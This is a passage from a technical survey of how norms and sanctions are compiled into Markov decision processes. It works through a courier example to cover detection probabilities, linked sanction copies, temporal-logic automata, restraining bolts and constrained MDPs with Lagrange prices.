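A countdown is enough for the suspended courier because she can do nothing while she waits. Other sanctions let the offender keep acting but remove some of her options or change what her actions do, so the model needs a full description of how the world works under the sanction. The 2010 construction by Fagundes and colleagues provides this with linked copies of the original MDP, one for each norm the agent considers breaking.

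Each norm's sanction consists of two tables of changes to its copy. One lists which actions are available in which states, and the other lists new transition probabilities. If the courier's sanction for using the bus lane is losing her van, the copy might remove "drive" from every state and lower the chance that she finishes a delivery on time.

Suppose the violating action would normally lead from s to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the enforcer detects the violation with probability D. In the linked model, the action leads to s′ in the original with probability (1 − D) P(s′ | s, a), and to the matching state in the copy with probability D P(s′ | s, a). The courier completes her lane trip either way, but one time in five she arrives in the copy, where she has no van. The enforced transition of 2014 instead replaces the agent's own move.

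The linked model is an ordinary MDP, so the proof above covers it. The designer doesn't have to change the rewards, since this kind of sanction has no separate penalty. Fagundes and colleagues describe links into the copies but none out of them, so a sanction lasts forever unless the designer adds a way back. For a suspension of five trips, the designer could chain five copies together and link the last one to the original.

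Li and colleagues use a similar structure for a different purpose. In their parking grid, an agent can profit from parking only once, so they define separate rewards for before and after it parks. This produces two layers of the same grid, joined at the parking cells.

When sanctions can combine, one copy of the world per norm is not enough. Suppose that the courier can lose her van for a bus-lane offence and her access to the pedestrian zone for parking on the pavement. She has no van in one copy and no access to the zone in another, but no copy combines the two losses. If she has already lost access to the zone and the camera then catches her in the bus lane, the link takes her to the copy without the van, where the zone is open to her again, so the second offence cancels the punishment for the first.

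The 2010 paper does not cover this case. The obvious solution is to copy the MDP for every combination of sanctions that can be in force. Two sanctions then need four versions, counting the original, and m sanctions need 2^m. Ten sanctions need 1,024 versions, so a map with 1,000 places becomes a model with more than a million states. Time limits add more versions, because a sanction that lasts up to five trips can have zero to five trips left. Three such sanctions need 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 versions.

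Some of these combinations may be impossible to reach, and norms that the agent will not consider breaking need no copies. Ordinary fines also need no copies, because nothing about the agent's situation changes once it has paid, so they are much easier to compile than sanctions that take away options. A fine that rises with each offence does require the state to include a record of past offences.

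### Enforcement that pays for itself

The enforcer can use the compiled MDP to predict how self-interested agents will respond to a given level of monitoring. Fagundes and colleagues did this in their 2014 simulation to find detection probabilities at which penalties covered the cost of enforcement without too many coordination problems.

Their agents moved one cell at a time along eight one-way lanes, between randomly assigned entrances and exits. The agents knew the norms and the detection probability but could see only their own position, so an agent driving the wrong way could obstruct others without taking that into account. Each simulation ran for a million steps, and the researchers varied the detection probability from 0.01 to 0.13, using the same value for every lane and cell.

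The enforced turn could stop an agent from completing a shortcut even without the penalty. If the enforcer inspects an agent once per cell with a detection probability of 0.03, the agent has a 0.97^10, or 74 per cent, chance of driving ten cells the wrong way without being turned round. At 0.13, the chance falls to 25 per cent.

With ten agents, the enforcer's profit peaked at a detection probability of 0.03 and stayed positive up to about 0.09. The courier's case helps explain why an enforcer that depends on penalties might prefer weak monitoring. With a fine of 25, she uses the lane as long as the detection probability is below 0.16. The enforcer's income from her rises with the detection probability to almost 4 a trip, then drops to zero when she switches to the road. The most profitable level of enforcement is therefore just below the level that would make her comply.

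The simulation's exact figures are hard to interpret because the paper gives two different penalties. Its text says a detected offender loses 0.1 reward units, but the formal template for the norms sets the penalty at 1.0. The enforcer loses 0.05 units for each sanction it carries out, so each sanction brings in a net 0.05 units under the first figure and 0.95 under the second. The penalty also affects how many agents break the norm. Reproducing the peak at 0.03 would therefore require knowing which penalty the simulation used.

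### Wrong beliefs about detection

An agent that compiles its own MDP has to use its own estimate of the detection probability. In a thesis on parking enforcement, Yahyaei (2025) similarly notes that drivers adjust their behaviour to the perceived probability of a citation.

A wrong belief does harm only if it puts the agent on the wrong side of the break-even point. Suppose the fine is 25, so the courier breaks even at 0.16, and the true probability is 0.2. If she believes it is 0.18, she takes the road, which is the right choice. If she believes it is 0.1, the lane seems worth 7.5 a trip, so she takes it. She earns 5 a trip on average, and her discounted total is 50 instead of 60.

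In Parking World, the no-parking grid of Meneguzzi and colleagues, stopping illegally gives a reward of 0.5 if undetected and −1 if detected. With detection probability D, the expected reward is 0.5(1 − D) − D = 0.5 − 1.5D, which is zero when D is one third. Every other cell except the destination gives a reward of −0.04, so if the alternative is an equally long route through ordinary cells, the break-even probability rises to 0.36.

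Therefore, only the agents that had learned with detection probabilities from 0 to 0.3 had reason to park. At the test's true detection probability of 0.5, parking yields an average reward of −0.25. The agent that had assumed no detection expected 0.5, so on average it received 0.75 less than it expected each time it parked. The agent that had assumed a probability of 0.3 expected 0.05, so it received 0.3 less on average.

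Meneguzzi and colleagues also say that agents which overestimated detection could have earned more by exploiting the lower rate, but this does not follow from these payoffs. Parking loses reward when the true probability of detection is 0.5, so those agents were right to avoid it despite their wrong beliefs. The claim would hold if the true probability were below the break-even point. At 0.2, for instance, parking would earn 0.2 on average, and an agent that believed the probability was 0.5 would miss this reward.

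The enforcer can encourage such overestimates by monitoring heavily when an agent arrives and less once it has settled on a policy. Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest this to reduce the cost of enforcement. It should work best on agents whose learning slows with experience, such as those of Li and colleagues, which eventually give less weight to each new visit to a cell. But it works only while the agents avoid the violation, because an agent that still occasionally tries the forbidden option will collect evidence that enforcement has relaxed.

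Agents that learn by trial and error also don't need the compiled reward to be written down. In Li and colleagues' simulation, agents receive the reward for illegal parking on some visits and the sanction on others. By averaging these outcomes, they estimate the same quantity that the formula calculates. A designer can still use the formula to predict the agents' behaviour without running the simulation.

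Sometimes the agent does not know the norm. In *NormGym* (2026), a test environment for artificial agents, a newcomer joins a community whose norm is hidden and stays the same throughout an episode. At each step, the newcomer receives the task reward, minus a fixed penalty λ if its behaviour violates the norm. This folds the sanction into the reward with a detection probability of 1. The complete state includes both the hidden norm and the visible surroundings, so the reward is a fixed function of the complete state but not of what the newcomer can see. If the newcomer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the norm forbids a move, the expected penalty is 0.3λ. However, the newcomer could also learn about the norm from a sanction, so a move may be worth trying once even if the expected penalty would make it not worth repeating regularly.

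### Enforcers that change their behaviour

If the detection probability follows a timetable or depends on the courier's own record, the formulas still work once the state includes the time or the record. The model is harder to repair when the enforcer reacts to what it learns. In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) study an enforcer that uses data on past infractions to choose when and how intensively to monitor. Its monitoring also determines which new data it collects, and the conditions it monitors change in ways it cannot observe directly. They find that past data are worthless to an enforcer that considers only the immediate benefit of monitoring.

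Suppose the bus-lane enforcer raises the detection probability from 0.2 to 0.5 when it finds many vans in the lane. With a fine of 15, a lane trip is worth 7 before the change and 2.5 after it. Under an MDP compiled with the 0.2 probability, every courier should take the lane, but if they all do, that probability will soon be wrong. Once they have moved to the road, the enforcer may relax its monitoring and make the lane attractive again.

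A courier who is one of thousands has almost no influence on this cycle, so she can treat the detection probability as changing independently of what she does. She can still use a compiled MDP if its state includes enough information to predict the next change. If she drives the only van in town, she cannot calculate the value of the lane without predicting how the enforcer will respond to her policy. This is a game between two decision-makers, and an ordinary MDP can represent her side only if the enforcer's strategy is fixed and known.

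## What if a norm or its sanction depends on what happened earlier?

In most of the examples so far, taking the lane always cost the same, because the norm, the fine and the detection probability were the same on every trip. But many rules depend on the past. A first offence may bring only a warning, and a toll may be due at closing time. The courier can then be at the same depot with the same two routes open to her, while the cost of taking the lane depends on what she did earlier.

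### A warning before the fine

Suppose the enforcer gives a warning for the first detected lane trip and a fine of 25 for every later one. With the detection probability still at 0.2, the expected fine for a lane trip is 0 while the courier's record is clean and 5 once she has a warning. To get an ordinary MDP, the designer adds one bit to the state that records whether the courier is "clean" or "warned".

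| Record | Choice | Reward | Next record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Lane | 10 | Clean with probability 0.8, warned with probability 0.2 |
| Clean | Road | 6 | Clean |
| Warned | Lane | 10 − 0.2 × 25 = 5 | Warned |
| Warned | Road | 6 | Warned |

With a warning on her record, she takes the road, because 6 is more than 5 and neither choice changes the record. That is worth 60. If she takes the lane while her record is clean, its value V satisfies

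V = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8V + 0.2 × 60),

which gives V = 20.8 / 0.28, or about 74.3. Always taking the road is worth 60, and taking the lane even after the warning is worth 67.9. So the best policy is to use the lane until the camera catches her, which takes five lane trips on average, and to use the road from then on.

The warning costs her no money, but it lowers the value of the next trip and everything after it from 74.3 to 60, a loss of 12.9 after discounting. That is less than the break-even fine of 20, so the warning does not deter her.

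Without the extra bit, the depot is a single state. A reward function then assigns one number to the lane and one to the road, and after either choice she is back at the depot with the same prospects. If the numbers differ, she should always take the route with the higher one. If they are equal, every policy is optimal, including ignoring the warning. So no reward on the original state makes "violate until warned, then comply" the only optimal behaviour. Averaging the fine over first and later offences does not help, because a fixed expected fine gives her no reason to change routes after a warning.

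Other records need more than one bit. If the warning lapses after ten trips, the record needs eleven values, one for a clean record and ten for the number of trips left. The courier then uses the lane until the camera catches her, takes the road for ten trips, and goes back to the lane. This policy is worth about 78.4. A fine that rises with each offence up to a maximum needs one value for each level. If the fine rises without limit, no finite number of values is enough.

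### When the past decides what counts as a violation

In the warning example, every lane trip is a violation and only the sanction depends on the record. For other norms, we cannot even say whether the agent is in breach without knowing what it did before. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, distinguish three kinds of obligation:

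- A punctual obligation applies at the moment when its condition holds, such as "in the daytime, take the road".
- A maintenance obligation starts with a trigger and requires the agent to keep something up until a deadline. For example, a courier who receives a warning must stay out of the lane until the end of the month.
- An achievement obligation also starts with a trigger, but the agent only has to do something once before the deadline. For example, a courier who uses the lane must pay a toll before the depot closes.

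A penalty that depends only on the present state and action is enough for punctual obligations. In Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), a theorem prover checks whether the norms forbid the agent's action in its present state, and the agent receives a fixed penalty if they do. This check can't detect a missed deadline unless the state records that the duty arose.

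Suppose the toll is 1 and the penalty for missing the deadline is 5, with certain detection. Just before closing time, the courier should pay if she used the lane that day and keep her money if she didn't. If the state includes only the place and the time, these two situations are the same state, and any reward function gives them the same best action. Charging 5 for each lane trip and refunding it on payment doesn't solve the problem, because a courier who had stayed on the road could pay the toll of 1 and collect a refund of 5.

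### From a norm to an automaton

As with the warning, the solution is to add the relevant part of the past to the state. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) give the simplest case, a reward only for the first time an agent reaches a goal. With one extra bit recording whether the agent has already reached the goal, the reward depends only on the state. They warn that constructing the enlarged MDP by hand can be very difficult in general. Researchers have therefore worked on automating it since a 1996 paper by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove.

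The automatic method starts from a formula. The designer lists some basic facts, such as "lane", "paid" and "closing", and labels each state with those that are true in it. A run of the process then produces a sequence of labels, called a trace. Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) is a language for describing such sequences. To the usual "and", "or" and "not" it adds operators for time, including "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". With F for "eventually", U for "until", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the violation of the toll rule is

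F(lane ∧ (¬paid U closing)).

In words, at some point she uses the lane and then does not pay before closing time.

The formula describes what a violation looks like, but as Neufeld and colleagues point out, no LTLf formula can express the obligation itself. The designer represents the obligation in the model by attaching a penalty to the formula. Norms have also been translated into temporal logic outside MDPs. *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents* (Panagiotidi, 2014) reduces norms to temporal logic formulas and builds them into the domain description that a planner uses.

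Standard algorithms turn an LTLf formula into a finite automaton, a device with a fixed set of states that updates its state as it reads each label. If lane use, payment and closing never happen in the same step, the automaton for the toll rule has three states.

| Present state | After a lane trip | After a payment | At closing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed | Toll owed | Nothing owed | Nothing owed |
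| Toll owed | Toll owed | Nothing owed | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged. The rule requires only that a payment follow each lane trip, so one payment can cover a whole day's trips, and the automaton does not need to count them.

LTLf cannot describe every rule that a finite automaton can track. For example, a toll on every second lane trip needs an automaton with only two states, but LTLf cannot express "every second". Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, use LDLf, an extension that covers everything a finite automaton can recognise, with no increase in worst-case complexity. Neither language can express a rule that needs unlimited counting, such as "never have used the lane more often than the road".

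### The product MDP

The last step is to run the automaton alongside the MDP. The states of the resulting product MDP are pairs (s, q), where s is a state of the original MDP and q is a state of the automaton. Let L(s′) be the labels of s′, and let u(q, L(s′)) be the automaton's next state when it reads those labels in state q. The transition probability from (s, q) to (s′, q′) under action a is P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = u(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise. The reward is the original reward, minus the penalty whenever the automaton enters its violated state.

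The trace determines the automaton's state, so each history of the original process matches exactly one history of the product, with the same probability and total reward. A policy that depends only on (s, q) is therefore a policy with memory in the original process, and it has the same value in both. Brafman and colleagues prove that their construction has this property, and they cite the 1996 theorem that an optimal policy for the product is also optimal for the original. Since the product is an ordinary MDP, it has a deterministic optimal policy that depends only on (s, q). In the toll example, if paying takes no time away from deliveries, that policy is to use the lane on every trip and pay once, just before closing.

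When offences are detected only by chance, the designer can still fold in a plain fine as before. In the warning example, however, the record changes only when the enforcer notices the offence, so detection must be one of the events that the automaton reads, and the courier must learn about it. If the warning letter arrives three weeks late, she doesn't know in the meantime which state of the product she is in, and the model no longer describes the choice she faces.

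### Weighing norms that conflict

Once each norm has its own automaton, an agent can compare how serious it is to break different norms. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) does this for a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. The robot must keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not talk to the person while they are speaking (weight 5), avoid damage to itself (weight 200), and not injure the person or allow an injury (weight 40,000). Each norm is a formula in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences that never end.

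The person keeps making messes, so the robot cannot keep the rooms clean for ever. If it maximised the probability of satisfying all its norms, every policy would score zero and it would have no basis for choosing. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot choose, at every step, both an ordinary action and which norms to suspend. Suspending a norm stops its automaton for that step and adds the norm's weight to a total. The robot looks for the policy with the lowest expected total, using a discount factor of 0.99.

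In one scenario, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801, or about 2.97, while the penalty for vacuuming the puddle would be at least 200, so the robot waits. In another, broken glass is on the floor and the person enters the room with probability 0.125 at each step. The expected penalty for leaving the glass for one step is at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage.

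If the robot can warn the person instead, it does so and leaves the glass. The person is probably on the phone, so interrupting carries an expected penalty of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving one room dirty for ever carries a penalty of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than the 200 for damage. With a discount factor of 0.996 instead of 0.99, the penalty for a permanently dirty room would be 250, and the robot would do better to vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

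Kasenberg and Scheutz left rewards out of their MDP. Norms take priority over the task, which a separate algorithm can pursue using whichever actions the norms leave open. The main practical obstacle is the size of the product, which combines the states of every norm's automaton. With four norms, each ordinary action comes in 2⁴ = 16 versions, one for each combination of keeping and suspending norms. The time and memory needed grow exponentially with the number of norms, and Kasenberg and Scheutz say the method quickly becomes intractable even for moderately sized sets of norms.

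### Restraining bolts

Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that their robot has all the transition probabilities in advance. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) applies temporal formulas to agents that learn by trial and error. An outside authority writes LTLf or LDLf formulas about the features of the world that matter to it, which may differ from those the agent uses for its own task. The agent receives an extra reward when its behaviour satisfies a formula, and it learns to pursue its task while conforming to the formulas as far as possible.

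Neufeld and colleagues found in 2024 that giving an agent a bonus for satisfying a norm can backfire when the norm is conditional. A formula such as "whenever you are at a tree, do not extract wood" is true at every step the agent spends away from trees. The agent therefore collects the bonus even when the norm does not apply, and it can collect more by making the task last longer.

They illustrate this with a merchant who earns 50 for extracting a resource such as wood and 100 for unloading it at a market. On the way, the merchant can linger in an area where bandits attack. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of r per step makes leaving the wood alone better than taking it only if r is above 103.1. But finishing the journey is better than lingering among the bandits only if r is below 60.0, so no bonus produces the right behaviour.

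The problem arises because the merchant's choices affect how many steps there are. For the courier, whose trips never end, a bonus of r on each lawful trip is equivalent to a bonus of r on every trip plus a penalty of r on each unlawful one. The bonus on every trip adds the same 10r to the value of every policy, so it does not affect her choice.

Neufeld and colleagues' solution, the normative restraining bolt, attaches penalties to formulas that describe violations, so an agent to whom no norm applies gains nothing by waiting. The bolt also handles repeated violations. The automaton for the toll rule stays in "violated" for ever, so after one missed deadline the courier would incur the penalty at every step and have no reason to pay again. The bolt's automaton for a punctual or achievement obligation instead returns to its starting state after each violation. For a maintenance obligation,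 it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the duty is still in force.

They tested the method in a larger version of the merchant's world. Without norms, the merchant learned to take the route with the most resources and to fight the bandits. Three sets of norms changed this behaviour:

- **A norm that applies after a violation.** The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas (penalty 5), and if attacked in one, must hand over the goods (penalty 120). The researchers set up the map so that the first dangerous area was unavoidable. The merchant gave up its goods there and then avoided the second area. Without the resetting rule, it would have had no reason to avoid the second area, because it would have incurred the penalty either way.
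- **An exception.** Extracting wood carries a penalty of 100, but a merchant who has no wood yet also receives a reward of 100 for doing so, which cancels the penalty. The merchant extracted wood exactly once.
- **A deadline.** After leaving home, the merchant must reach the market before sunset (penalty 50). It took a shorter and less profitable route and arrived in time.

Only the deadline needs an automaton with memory. The other norms refer to the merchant's current state and action, and the state already records whether the merchant is carrying wood. The researchers found the penalties by trial and error and report one learned path for each set of norms, so the case studies are evidence that the method can represent these norms, but not that it will enforce them reliably elsewhere. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), by the same three researchers,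 replaces the trial and error with an algorithm that calculates the penalties for norms ranked by priority.

### Keeping the product small

Adding memory to the state makes the model Markov again but also larger. In the worst case, the number of states in the automaton for a single formula is doubly exponential in the formula's length, although Brafman and colleagues say that its size is usually manageable. The toll rule needs only two states once the automaton resets after a violation.

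The number of norms is often the bigger problem. Their automata multiply the states, as combined sanctions did, so twenty deadline rules like the toll, with two states each, give about a million combinations for every state of the original MDP. Brafman and colleagues prove that if each automaton is as small as possible, merging states cannot shrink the combined automaton, because the model must distinguish the rewards for different formulas. A designer can still add a new norm's automaton to the product without rebuilding the rest.

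If the courier can have at most three duties open at once, however, only 1,351 of the million combinations are possible. An algorithm can avoid generating the rest by starting from the initial state and adding a new state only when some action leads to it. Thiébaux and colleagues designed their translation for search methods that work this way and may explore only a fraction of the MDP. The translation does not always produce the smallest equivalent MDP, but it avoids enumerating states that the search would never visit. They describe a trade-off between the effort of producing a small MDP and the effort of solving a larger one, and the best balance depends on the solution method.

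Recent work also tries to shrink the automata themselves. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) uses automata that sometimes allow a choice between several next states, which can make them more compact than deterministic ones. *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (2025) also aims to reduce the number of states. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) builds the choice between automaton states into the product MDP by adding actions that change the automaton's state but leave the world unchanged, so the agent's policy makes the choice.

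Learning in the product is also difficult because the signal can arrive late. A courier who misses the toll deadline incurs the penalty at closing time, perhaps many trips after the lane trip that created the duty. Brafman and colleagues suggest giving partial rewards earlier to guide the learner, but leave this to future work.

A learner that stores a separate value for every state and action also runs out of memory when there are too many states. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) apply normative restraining bolts to a Pac-Man maze with 55 food pellets. Since each pellet is either present or eaten, there are up to 2⁵⁵ arrangements, or about 36 quadrillion, before counting the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts. They therefore use neural networks to estimate the values or the policy, and search for suitable penalties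 by training agents with different ones and comparing the results. The product MDP still defines the problem, but the theorem about optimal policies applies only to exact solutions, which neural networks are not guaranteed to find.

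## Can a limit on violations be replaced by a price per violation?

Under an expected fine, the courier may use the bus lane as often as she is willing to pay for it. But a rule-maker may care more about how often violations happen than about what they cost the offender. Suppose the dispatcher replaces the fines with a cap and tells the courier to use the lane on at most one trip in four, on average. The cap covers every trip in the lane, whether or not the enforcer notices it.

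### Constrained MDPs

A constrained MDP (CMDP) has a reward function like any other MDP, plus one or more cost functions, each with a limit. The goal is to maximize expected discounted reward while keeping each expected discounted cost within its limit. For the courier, the cost is 1 for a lane trip and 0 for a road trip. If she always took the lane, her discounted total of violations would be 10, so her limit, a quarter of that, is 2.5.

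It is easier to solve a CMDP by choosing how much time the agent spends on each action than by choosing the policy directly. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, defines the occupancy measure of a policy as

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

This is the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. With a discount factor of 0.9, the courier's first trip makes up 10 per cent of the total, her second 9 per cent and her third 8.1 per cent. If we multiply each share by the matching reward and add up the results, we get the average reward per step, which is (1 − γ) times the discounted total. We can calculate the average cost per step in the same way.

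Rewards and costs are therefore linear in the shares, and the best shares x(s, a) are the solution of a linear program:

maximise Σ x(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ b

and Σ_a x(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′,

with no share below zero. Here c is the cost function, b is the limit on the average cost per step, and μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The last equation requires the time spent in a state to match the rate at which the agent starts there or arrives from elsewhere. Standard software solves such programs quickly. In each state, the policy then takes each action with a probability proportional to its share.

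The result is a stationary policy, whose choice of action, possibly random, depends only on the present state. Szepesvári proves that every policy, even one that depends on the whole past, has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy. An agent in a CMDP therefore gains nothing from memory, as in an ordinary MDP, but it may need to randomise.

The courier chooses only between the lane and the road, so her program has two unknowns, x_lane and x_road. It maximises 10x_lane + 6x_road, where the two shares add up to 1 and x_lane is at most 0.25. The best stationary policy takes the lane with probability 0.25 and earns 7 a trip, for a discounted total of 70.

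### The price that makes every policy equal

If the dispatcher replaces the cap with a price for each lane trip, the price works like the expected fine. She always takes the lane if the price is below 4 and never takes it if the price is above 4. At exactly 4, using the lane a quarter of the time is optimal, but so is every other mixture of the two routes, so no price makes that mixture the only best choice.

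Such a price is called a Lagrange multiplier, and its optimal value here is 4. Raising the cap from 0.25 to 0.26 would raise the courier's earnings by 0.04 a trip, so one more permitted violation is worth 4 to her. If she pays 4 for each lane trip and receives 1 per trip for her allowance of 0.25 violations, she ends up with 7 a trip, the same as under the cap. But she ends up with 7 whatever she does, so the optimal price can be used to calculate how much the best policy earns, but not to identify that policy.

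Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that every optimal policy of the CMDP is also optimal at the right price, but that other policies can be optimal at that price too, and some of those break the limit.

Szepesvári calls the contrary belief "the scalarization fallacy". If charging the optimal price were enough, the CMDP would become an ordinary MDP on the same states, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. Yet in some CMDPs every deterministic policy is worse than the best randomised one. The courier's is an example, because always taking the lane breaks the cap and always taking the road earns only 60. (Preferring a mixture to both of its ingredients also conflicts with a standard axiom of rational choice.)

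He compares this with rock, paper, scissors. If Bob picks each move with probability one third, Alice breaks even on average whatever she plays. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. She leaves him nothing to exploit only if she also picks each move with probability one third. Similarly, always taking the lane at a price of 4 looks optimal for the courier only because the price is fixed. A dispatcher who could respond to her would raise it.

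### When the best policy depends on the starting point

Szepesvári also gives an example with two states, left and right. In the left state, the agent can stay, which gives no reward, or move right, which gives a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1. In the right state, it can only stay, which gives a reward of 1 and has a cost of −1. The expected cost must not exceed 0, and the discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts.

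If the agent starts on the left with probability β > 1/2, the best policy is to move right with probability (1 − β)/β. This is two thirds for β = 0.6, one quarter for β = 0.8, and zero for β = 1. The left state is the same in each case, but the agent can move more often when β is lower because of the credit it would have collected in runs that began on the right.

An ordinary MDP has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, so finding it doesn't require such information. The example also bears on fairness, because if a dispatcher applies one average cap to a whole fleet, how often a courier at one depot may use the bus lane depends on how many of her colleagues work from depots without a bus lane.

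### How far a price falls short

The courier's problem is an extreme case because the tie affects the only decision she makes. Suppose instead that each trip goes to one of ten equally likely destinations, and that the lane's advantage over the road ranges from 1 for the first to 10 for the last, in steps of 1. Under the cap of one trip in four, the best policy uses the lane for the destinations where it is worth 9 and 10, and half the time for the one where it is worth 8. The right price is 8, which gives the correct choice for nine destinations and a tie for the one where the lane is worth 8. With a price slightly above 8, she uses the lane on 20 per cent of trips, which is within the cap, but her average gain from it falls from 2.3 to 1.9 a trip.

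Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that with M limits, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With a single limit, the agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state. If the agent spends little time in that state, a well-chosen price has nearly the same effect as the limit.

However, the right price depends on the circumstances. If roadworks reduce the value of the road from 6 to 5, a price of 4.5 that used to keep the courier out of the lane will no longer do so, and she will use the lane on every trip. A cap of one in four would still limit her to one trip in four.

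In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained simulated robots to move forward while keeping their average motor torque below 25 per cent. With a fixed price of 0.1 on torque, the HalfCheetah robot used 13.9 per cent but earned almost no reward, while the Humanoid robot still used 28.5 per cent. When the price was adjusted during training, all six robots ended at 26.7 per cent or less, although three were slightly over the limit. Adjusting the price did not always help. The Walker2d robot used 24.6 per cent and scored 3,364 with no price, but used 25.2 per cent and scored 592 with an adjusted one.

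### Finding a policy that never randomises

Many people would object to a courier who tosses a coin to decide whether to break a rule. Szepesvári mentions accountability, reproducibility and explainability as reasons to avoid randomising. If the courier may not randomise and considers only the current state, she must take the road every time and loses 10 of the 70. If she can count trips, she can take the lane on trips 3, 7, 11 and so on, which uses 23.6 per cent of the discounted total and earns 69.4.

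In larger problems, restricting the search to deterministic policies makes it much harder. Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, proved that finding the best deterministic policy under constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. Even deciding whether some deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard.

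The proof uses the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a round tour that visits every junction on a map exactly once. The map has N junctions, and the agent starts at a depot and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is there. A deterministic stationary policy always leaves a given junction by the same exit, so the agent either never returns to the depot, for a discounted total of 1, or returns every m steps after visiting m different junctions, for a total of 1 / (1 − γ^m). A lower and an upper limit can together require the total to be exactly 1 / (1 − γ^N). A deterministic policy can meet both limits only by touring all N junctions, so a fast way to decide whether such a policy exists would also be a fast way to decide whether a tour exists. An agent that randomises can reach the same total by mixing shorter loops with longer ones, and the linear program finds such a mixture without solving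 the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

The proof needs two limits. With a single limit on expected cost, we can check whether any policy meets it by minimising the cost, which is an ordinary MDP problem. Finding the best deterministic policy is still NP-hard, but McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, showed how to approximate it as closely as desired in polynomial time. His method swaps the roles of reward and cost. The state records how much reward the agent still has to earn, and the agent minimises the cost of earning it. The method does not extend to several limits, where even approximation is provably intractable.

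### Adjusting the price

A dispatcher who does not know the right price can start with a guess, raise the price when the courier exceeds the cap, and lower it when she stays below the cap. Suppose the price starts at 0, rises by 0.75 after each lane trip and falls by 0.25 after each road trip. The courier takes the lane whenever the price is below 4. She takes it on her first six trips, which brings the price to 4.5. Three road trips then lower the price to 3.75, the next lane trip raises it to 4.5, and the pattern repeats.

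In the long run she uses the lane on exactly one trip in four, but at each price her policy is either to always take it or to never take it. If the designer stops training at an arbitrary moment and keeps the last policy, that policy will be one of these two extremes. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows the same oscillation in a standard algorithm on a problem much like the courier's, with one state and two actions.

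The usual proofs for this type of algorithm apply to a mixture of all the policies that training produced. To use the mixture, the designer has to store every policy and pick one at random. A courier who did this would have a one-in-four chance of drawing "always take the lane" and breaking the rule on every trip, even though the cap would hold on average over the draw.

Researchers disagree about whether adjusting the price and the policy at different speeds can make the last policy settle. Tessler and colleagues change the price slowly, so the policy has time to adapt to each price, and they prove that both converge to a point within the limit. Szepesvári argues that changing the price more slowly than the policy cannot work in general. In his simulation, which has one state and two actions, the policy kept swinging between its extremes when the price changed more slowly, but converged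 when the policy did. He had not seen a complete proof that making the policy the slower one works.

The two findings are compatible because convergence proofs like that of Tessler and colleagues usually require the best policy to change smoothly with the price, but the courier's best policy jumps from "always" to "never" at a price of 4.

One remedy is to smooth out the jump. Lu and colleagues add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices, which makes the best policy unique at every price. If the bonus has a weight of 0.5, the courier's best probability of taking the lane is 1 / (1 + e^((λ − 4)/0.5)) at price λ, which equals 0.25 when the price is about 4.55. A price can therefore single out the right policy, but only with a bonus that depends on the policy's probabilities rather than on what the courier did on a given trip, so the reward is no longer Markov.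 The weight also needs careful choice, because a small one makes the policy very sensitive to the price. With a weight of 0.1, the right price is 4.11, and a price of 4.2 would cut her lane use to 12 per cent.

Their simplest algorithm updates the policy and the price together and guarantees that its last policy is close to optimal. In the worst case, halving the error multiplies the number of updates by about 32, ignoring logarithmic factors, or by about 11 if training begins with a policy already nearly optimal for the starting price. The factor was about 1,000 for an earlier method by other researchers, which was limited to finite horizons.

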